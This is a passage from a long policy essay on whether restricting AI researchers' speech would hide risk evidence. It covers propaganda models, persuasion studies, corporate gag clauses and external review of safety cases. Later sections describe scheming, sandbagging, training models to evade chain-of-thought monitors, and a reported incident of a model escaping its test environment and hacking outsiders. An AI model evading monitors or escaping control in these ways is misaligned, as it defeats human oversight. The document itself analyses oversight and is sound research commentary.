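*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) tries to explain the American tobacco industry's success by studying an audience that takes results at face value. In 1954, an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to cigarettes and questioned the rest. The industry did not need to fake results, because when data are noisy, some studies will always support the wrong conclusion.

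In their computer model, a group of scientists compares two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those who prefer A use A, which produces no new evidence about B.

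Policymakers in the model run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs in the same way. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those that favour A. These results are all real, but the policymakers do not allow for how the propagandist chose them.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the simulation a thousand times and looked at the runs in which the scientists correctly settled on B. Without the propagandist, policymakers lagged a little behind the scientists but mostly reached the same conclusion. With the propagandist, they often became nearly certain that A was better, even though every scientist was at least 99% sure that B was.

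One of their cases shows why. Twenty scientists each try B ten times a round, and B succeeds 55% of the time. By chance, about 26% of these experiments produce more failures than successes. Once everybody is testing B, the propagandist has about five misleading results to pass on in each round. Bayes' rule here weighs each success as one point for B and each failure as one point against. A scientist's full results average one point for B per round. The misleading results total nearly 16 points against B per round, or about 0.8 for every scientist in the network. A policymaker would have to listen directly to about 16 of the 20 scientists to offset them. If policymakers ignored repeats of results they had already seen, about nine would be enough.

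The propagandist fails when experiments are large. With a hundred trials each, only about 13% would point the wrong way, and with a thousand trials fewer than one in a thousand would. A bigger gap between A and B has a similar effect. Adding more scientists does not necessarily help, since a policymaker who can listen to only a few gains nothing from the newcomers, while the propagandist has more results to pick from. (Scientists in such models sometimes do better when they share less, but a slower debate can also give the propagandist more time.)

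In another version, the propagandist pays for experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. The best tactic is to make each experiment as small as possible. With enough money for a thousand trials, the propagandist could run a thousand one-trial experiments and publish only the failures, about 450 if B works 55% of the time. Adding independent scientists does help in this version, because the propagandist does not use their results. When the team replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result on each side every round, policymakers took longer to accept that B was better.

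AI developers are well placed to select evidence in this way, with or without bad intentions. A company can run many small safety tests on a model and publish only the ones the model passed. If the law or a contract stops its researchers from describing the others, officials hear from fewer independent people and the company's selection influences them more. Banning the company's announcements as well would remove the selection, but it would leave officials with whatever they believed at the start. People who want AI development to stop can also select, by publicising only the alarming results, which would make officials too fearful in the same way.

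The model probably overstates the danger in one respect, because real officials know that companies have products to sell. It also does not estimate how common misleading results are in AI safety research, so it cannot show how badly a particular restriction would mislead anybody.

### Whether warnings change minds

The largest experiments suggest that people respond to warnings, though not by much. All this would matter less if they ignored them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

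The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. Evidence from a ten-point version of the question was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce people's worry about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, which remained their greater concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, likewise concluded, partly from testing messages on 1,063 people, that nearby harms concern the public more than talk of extinction does.

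A longer encounter can have a bigger effect, at least on people who choose to attend one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and Kestin gave counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

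The change in estimates came mostly from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. The speaker also co-wrote the study.

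The source of a warning also seems to matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people registered their reactions while listening to a script. The July script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders. The new script was much more persuasive, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

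This is suggestive, but the summary doesn't give the number of participants, and the script changed in other ways between the two rounds. The August version also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less resistant.

Neither test involved ordinary researchers, whom the proposed restriction would silence. People seem willing to listen to some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. About a fifth trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, but others trusted sources that included AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations. According to the institute, people who knew more about current AI recognised its risks more readily, while those who knew less were more inclined to rely on AI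 companies for guidance. The survey cannot show that knowledge caused the concern, but it suggests that less informed people would turn to the companies if independent researchers fell silent.

### People who have already decided

Decent evidence supports a version of the LessWrong commenter's claim that new information will not move people who have already dismissed the danger. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI examine one another's reasons. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

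Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something similar among 111 AI experts. He randomly assigned them a short reading, either one of three warnings or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of them continued past the reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

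But both projects mostly tested years-old arguments, while the commenter's claim was about new findings. A sceptic who has already heard an argument has no reason to change their mind when they hear it again. In the forecasting project, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of events rather than the debate. They said policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

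A small change in someone's estimate also doesn't mean that they have failed to learn. In the earlier example, a free researcher's warning is eight times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. That warning should move a person who began at 20% up to 67%, but a person who began at 0.12%, like the median sceptic, up to only about 1%. Both have given the warning the same weight. Several independent warnings, or one with much stronger evidence behind it, would be needed to alarm the sceptic, and a restriction on risk evidence makes both harder to get.

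Field also found that many experts had considered the arguments less fully than the commenter supposed. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Experts who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who were already worried may have read more about it. Still, an AI expert who dismisses the danger may not have examined the case for it.

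The commenter may therefore be right about a small group of committed sceptics, but everybody else could lose a lot, including reassurance. If the danger turns out to be smaller than people fear, researchers need to be able to publish the evidence for that too. None of these studies checked whether the people who changed their minds ended up closer to the truth.

Incidents might partly persuade the public without help from researchers, as the reaction to the Hugging Face story suggests. But somebody had to establish what the model had done and publish it, and a broad ban on risk evidence could have prevented that. Even after the story was public, most people in the focus groups first learned of it from the script.

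## What employers' gag clauses and publication reviews have done

AI companies already limit what their researchers may say, mostly through the employment contract. A confidentiality clause forbids staff to disclose unpublished work, whether it concerns methods or dangers. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, sometimes for life, so it can block a warning based only on public facts. Staff also usually need the company's approval to publish a paper. Companies wrote these rules to protect their business, not to slow AI down, but the rules still show how AI researchers behave when they could lose something by speaking, and how reviewers use their power to stop a paper.

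### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026. She left because of the company's current military work, not because she feared a future AI catastrophe, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to disregard it. A second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work the same month. The two resignations prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts for the clause, and some found it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

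Some of these people had apparently forgotten what they signed, or had never taken it in. If the staff were unaware of the clause, the public could hardly have allowed for it when interpreting their silence.

The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November, after reading one of the contracts and interviewing two employees. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises the report. The employees feared that the clause could stop researchers from warning the public about the technology they build. Dozens of staff discussed it internally, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee from the Post's report, who said that the public "deserves to know" and that staff speaking out is often the only way people learn of harms.

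Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson's statement to the Post: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. It has removed the lifetime ban from new hires' contracts, though according to Radar Digital the change affects only what they may say after leaving. Existing staff want their contracts amended too, but Google has not done so. It has not disclosed how many people the old terms bind.

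The staff have a reasonable complaint, because anyone thinking of speaking out has to weigh a signed contract against an executive's announcement, which Google could later withdraw. Liguori had been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". Defending a lawsuit against a company worth trillions of dollars could ruin an engineer even if the engineer eventually won. A clause that no court would uphold can still keep people quiet, and one DeepMind employee suspected that this was the intention, saying "the reason is to basically intimidate people". British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even by former staff, but not criticism in general, so a researcher has to guess whether a remark would be protected. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people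 withhold lawful speech because they fear punishment or cannot tell what the law allows.

Removing the clause from every contract would let people give warnings, but the confidentiality terms would remain. A former employee could call Google's safety testing careless, but could not publish the test results that would prove it. Much of Liguori's criticism needed no new disclosures, because journalists had already published leaked documents about its subject, Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* reveals more of what happened inside the company. It describes how its author sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and heard senior managers insist that Google would not sign a Pentagon deal that it later signed.

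### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used harsher terms until 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, refused, expecting this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

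After Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that bore his signature and allowed OpenAI to take the equity back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never taken back any equity, the threat alone had been enough to get some staff to sign. The ban on mentioning the agreement had also kept away the publicity that later led OpenAI to drop the clause.

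Some people criticised the company openly at the time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, as writing when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He gave one concrete detail, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

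In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that AI companies hold a lot of private information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop using or enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to take those concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who gave the public confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed.

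All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The company had already given up its exit clause, so they presumably feared for their jobs or their standing with colleagues, which changes to the exit papers could not protect.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. The company mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited press coverage of the insiders' warnings in a letter questioning Altman about safety. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. It stopped using them and said it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern.

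Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the letter as part of a longer pattern in which a technology company funds an ethics or safety team, executives lose interest, some of the team go public, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. If that account is right, ending the gag clauses would let the public hear about the neglect of safety work, but mostly after the people doing it had given up on it.

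### Speaking out in 2026

Two years later, people leaving the leading companies say a lot in public. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were trapped in a race. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior people tend to be more concerned.

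Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits them with uniting three senators from opposing sides of the AI debate behind one bill. New York's city council invited him to testify alongside representatives of the AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

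David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, left soon afterwards. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) presents that comparison as central to Robinson's case. He wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, that this guarantees failures, and that the failures are growing with the systems' abilities. His evidence included the break-in at Hugging Face, which was already public. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

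Coxon and Robinson had presumably seen unpublished test results, but in the passages that the press quoted, they gave only forecasts, opinions about the companies, and facts that readers could have found elsewhere. A reader who trusts them has good reason to worry more but cannot check why the two are worried, and a reader inclined to dismiss them has nothing specific to answer.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over more sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both sides. OpenAI had invited METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was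 his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter about the dismissals said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. The three feared that the firings, and OpenAI's description of them, had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI maintained that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also sent its staff a memo. OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was. Outsiders cannot settle the argument without seeing the material and judging whether it contained trade secrets or only evidence about safety. Colleagues deciding what they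 may tell an investigator face the same uncertainty, and their safest course is to say less, whichever side is right.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a slight exception, since an outside group wrote it. But OpenAI had invited METR, which depended on what the company's staff felt able to tell it.

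### Reviewing papers before publication

A publication review can stop evidence of risk before anyone outside the company hears of it. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed current and former DeepMind researchers and reported that the company had tightened its publication reviews. Papers on generative AI that it considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several staff members that publication was worthwhile. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

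This kind of embargo mainly affects methods, and it resembles a mild, temporary version of what the LessWrong commenter wants. But one current employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rivals, and had stopped another about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The accounts of the blocked papers come from a single anonymous source, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do show how it could happen, since a reviewer who is allowed to hold back a paper for giving away a method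 can use the same procedure to hold back an embarrassing one.

Wired reported something similar about OpenAI's economists in December 2025. Four people told the magazine that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses, and at least two members of the team had left. One who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI told Wired that it had hired a chief economist and broadened the research, which covers disruption as well as benefits.

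If the four are right, officials would face the selection problem that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, even if every paper OpenAI published were accurate. Economists elsewhere can study job losses without OpenAI's permission, which limits the damage, but they don't have its records of how people use ChatGPT.

Other insiders have described the same pressure. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish, and that this discouraged work on the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for such systems, left in October 2024 partly because he felt the limits on his publishing had become too tight. He still thought it reasonable for a company to have a publication policy, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's.

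In the best-known case, in 2020, Google rejected a paper on the dangers of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru said Google then fired her, while the company said she had resigned (Fortune, 2020). Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. Gebru and her co-authors published it a few months later, and the dispute helped make it one of the most widely read papers on the subject. The review's effect on other researchers considering critical papers is harder to see, because the public doesn't hear about papers they decide not to write.

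### A survey of Canadian government scientists

Surveys can reach people who stay silent, and a large one covers Canadian government scientists. From about 2007, federal departments tightened their media rules so that scientists needed approval before giving interviews. In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, had the polling firm Environics invite 15,398 scientists, researchers and engineers in more than forty departments and agencies to take an online survey. Of these, 4,069 (26%) replied, and the union published the results as *The Big Chill*.

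People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the union had its own quarrel with the government, which denied silencing anyone. The last column of the table is therefore based on the most cautious assumption, that nobody who ignored the survey would have agreed with the statement.

| Statement | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all those invited |
|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 24% |
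| They could not publicly criticise a harmful decision by their department without facing retaliation | 86% | 23% |
| Someone had prevented them from answering the public or the media in the past five years | 37% | 10% |
| Someone had asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% | 6% |

Even on that assumption, nearly a thousand people said that someone had asked them to change or omit information. The true shares probably lie between the two columns. The top two rows show what scientists believed would happen to them, and the bottom two show what they said had happened. Far more people felt unable to speak than had been stopped, as one would expect if everyone else keeps quiet after seeing a few people refused.

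Media coverage of climate science, Environment Canada's most prominent subject, fell by more than 80% after the new rules, according to an internal department analysis that reached the press in 2010. Journalists often had to file the same day and could not wait for approval. The rules may not have caused the whole decline, since editors can lose interest in a subject for other reasons.

A new government publicly lifted the restriction in November 2015 and told the scientists they could speak. When the union surveyed them again in 2017, 53% still felt unable to talk freely to the media, down from 90%. DeepMind's staff have so far received only an assurance that Google will not enforce a clause that remains in their contracts.

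### How a law would differ

Someone who wants to slow AI down could object that most of these rules were made to protect employers from embarrassment, and that a law written for the public's benefit would have no reason to restrict criticism. This objection is fair for warnings. A law against spreading training methods could expressly allow any researcher to call a project reckless, and could also cancel private gag clauses. The public might then hear more warnings than it does now.

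Risk evidence would be harder to protect, because someone would have to decide whether a paper reveals too much about methods. Scientists in the Canadian departments reported being asked to alter findings for non-scientific reasons, even though the departments had no product to sell and a duty to the public. Officials who had approved an AI system, or based a treaty on it, would have their own motive to rule that an unwelcome result revealed too much.

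These cases offer little evidence about whether such rules slow AI development. DeepMind's embargo might have delayed competitors by up to six months on some methods, but nobody has measured this, and AI advanced quickly while all of these rules were in force.

A criminal law would probably silence more people than the contracts have. Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune and Liguori to risk a lawsuit, but fewer researchers would risk prison. A contract also binds only the people who signed it, so a university scientist can publish criticism that a DeepMind employee cannot. Cunningham could say more after leaving OpenAI for METR, as could Brundage after leaving to work independently, but a law covering the whole field would still have applied to them.

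## What outsiders need to know to check a safety case

When a researcher warns that a system is dangerous, the developer can answer with a safety case, which someone then has to check. How much a speech restriction would hinder the check depends on which facts the checker needs. Some of these facts concern methods for building AI, which the LessWrong commenter wanted only cleared researchers to share. Others have little to do with methods, such as how a company worded the questions in a staff survey.

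### How a safety case is put together

Safety cases were first formalized in Britain, and engineers now write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings as well as AI, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The older approach was to give companies rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules did not make companies think through everything that could go wrong with their own systems.

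A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that its system is safe enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it needs an objective (how safe is safe enough), arguments, evidence, and a scope, such as the setting in which the case holds. Test results count as a safety case only if somebody explains why they are good enough. Most practitioners believe the method works, but there is little hard evidence either way.

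Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took it apart. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The top claim is that the model, as the company uses it internally, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
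2. One sub-claim is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the ablest humans, and it would need basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running.
3. The other sub-claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. The argument joins them. If severe harm takes both abilities and the model does not have both, it cannot do the harm.
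5. To show that harm takes both abilities, DeepMind cites published research and its own analysis of threats. To show that the model lacks one, it reports scores on test tasks.
6. A reviewer then looks for doubts that would break one of these steps. For example, the model might have done badly in the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers write the safety cases for their own systems, so the people with the best information also have a reason to judge those systems too favourably. Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports arguing that the risk from particular models is very low. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted to require structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It was still working on a framework for these documents,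 and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI published an account of its own safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It sandboxes models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse after release.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) lists four arguments a developer can make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, for instance because it knows nothing about bioweapons. The second is that supervision would stop a model that has the knowledge to cause one. The third is that there is evidence the model would choose not to cause one even if it were free to. The fourth is that another AI system, which the developer trusts, has judged the model safe. Developers have mostly relied on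 the first argument, and Schulz expects it to fail as models improve.

This would make outsiders more dependent on what developers tell them. Anyone who can use a model can try to disprove a claim that it can't do something dangerous by getting it to do that thing. Claims about how the model is supervised, or about what it would choose to do, depend much more on what happens inside the company.

### A case that rests on the model's written reasoning

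Schulz works out one such argument, which relies on reading the chain of thought. One danger is that a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the company. The developer's top claim is that the model cannot do this unnoticed, and the developer supports this with two sub-claims. The first is that the model cannot plan and carry out the escape without writing out its reasoning. The second is that if it does write out its reasoning, a monitor will detect the plan and stop it.

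The developer cannot assume that a model writes down its actual reasoning. Models sometimes reach an answer for reasons they never mention, or compose a justification afterwards. The two-part argument allows for this. Some tasks are too long for a model to do without notes, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, so its notes have to include the steps. A model can leave out its reasons for an easy choice without undermining the safety case, as long as it can't do anything dangerous without notes.

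To support the first sub-claim, the developer repeats its tests for dangerous abilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. The results can overstate what the model can do without written reasoning, because it may work through the problem in its answer instead of its normal scratch space. They can also understate it, because the model may be sandbagging or the testers may have overlooked a trick, such as adding meaningless filler, which gives some models extra room to compute.

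To test the second sub-claim, testers help the model hide from the monitor. They explain how the monitor works, suggest disguises, give the model private space to plan in, and run an automated search for better disguises. Finally, they train the model directly against the monitor. With enough of this training, models evade it completely. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes experiments in which a small model with 8 billion parameters learned in this way to fool a monitor built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Monitors did well when the task required the model to reason, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading the monitor, and the monitor read it.

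The developer may have caused the same effect by accident when training the model. If training penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned something bad, the model may have learned to leave such things out.

Somebody checking a safety case would ask how the model was trained before reading any transcripts, because training that penalises suspicious reasoning can make a dangerous model look clean. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of models of some type have a dangerous aim, and that testers who read the reasoning find nothing suspicious in 95% of the harmless ones. If training left the reasoning alone, perhaps 20% of the dangerous models would also look clean, and a model that looks clean would have about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, perhaps 90% of the dangerous models would look clean, and the chance would still be nearly 10%,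 so the testers would have learned almost nothing. A reviewer who cannot find out which training the model had, and thinks both equally likely, would put the chance at about 6%.

The table sets out what that person needs to know, and what would happen to each item if the law forbade sharing methods.

| What a reviewer needs to know | Would a ban on sharing methods hide it? | What outsiders would take on trust |
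|---|---|---|
| Architecture: how much the model can work out without writing anything down | Yes | That dangerous plans have to appear in the written reasoning |
| Training: whether it rewarded tidy or innocent-looking reasoning | Yes | That clean reasoning is a sign of good behaviour |
| Test results, with and without written reasoning | Not the scores, but probably the techniques for getting the model's best performance | That the testers tried hard enough |
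| Monitoring: how much of the model's work the monitors cover and how often they miss something | No, because this concerns supervision | Nothing extra, although a company may keep details back for security |

Under such a ban, outsiders could still check that the monitor detects a dangerous plan that is visible to it, but not that a dangerous plan would have to be visible to it. Without that second point, the top claim has no support.

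A supporter of the ban could answer that the relevant facts can be stated briefly and reveal little about how to build anything. For example, the statement "We did not penalise suspicious reasoning" would not help a competitor. The law could let developers make such statements while keeping the training recipe secret, and the public would then have the developer's word on those facts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an idea of how far outsiders can trust a company's word. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the models did not do unusually large amounts of computation between written tokens, and that training had not penalised reasoning about deception. Anthropic first replied that training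 had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

Anthropic seems to have been wrong about its own training, and it discovered this because an outsider could ask a second question. Nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone. The public still cannot read the answers, although Anthropic later published some information about how it had dealt with such pressure. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

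### METR's confidential review of four companies

METR tried confidential review on a larger scale in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also answered a questionnaire about matters it had not made public, such as what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public report on all four after the companies decided which of their unpublished facts it could include. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

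In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also judged that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard. Its grounds correspond closely to the rows of the table above. Information about architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR tested models without their reasoning on four benchmarks, ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be, and collected information about the companies' monitoring.

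METR could run the tests itself, but it depended on the companies for the facts about architecture and training, and everyone else depends on METR for them. A ban on disclosing methods, with an exception for cleared reviewers, would create much the same dependence. The statement about training also covers only what the companies meant to do, and several developers have admitted to training on the chain of thought by accident.

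To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company playing the part of a hostile model, and managed to disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes, as they would to a model's reasoning. METR could publish this evidence about danger and supervision without explaining how to train a model.

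The terms of the exercise favoured the companies. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Each company could also redact or anonymise its unpublished information. METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, but METR itself decided what counted as important.

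METR disclosed that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR itself sometimes dropped an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said it made such choices because it needed good working relationships with them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some had held that right under earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

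The removed details would have strengthened METR's conclusions, so readers saw a weaker argument for the same result. Readers will find it harder to allow for the missing unflattering claims. A customer or regulator choosing between two of these companies would want the comparison that METR avoided.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, described its other limits in the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to outline its argument before it wrote the questions. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, such as models that reason in a form people cannot read. All four companies said they did not use such designs. Because METR could not ask open-ended questions, it had little chance of finding a danger it had not thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

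Confidentiality also limited whom the reviewers could consult. For three weeks, the researcher at Anthropic had to hide his reactions in meetings with his own manager to avoid revealing how the work was going. Cotra would prefer total research transparency, which would let outsiders discuss their thinking with anyone from the first day.

The commenter's scheme would remove some of these obstacles. Resident inspectors with legal powers would not have to justify each question to a company's lawyers, and they could look at the training code themselves. But they still couldn't discuss it with anyone who lacked a clearance, which under the commenter's rules would include most of the world's AI scientists.

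Voluntary access has widened since METR's exercise. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards and the alignment of its models from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The rules cover disputes, conversations with employees, and when the assessors may publish.

### What outside reviewers have caught

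In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

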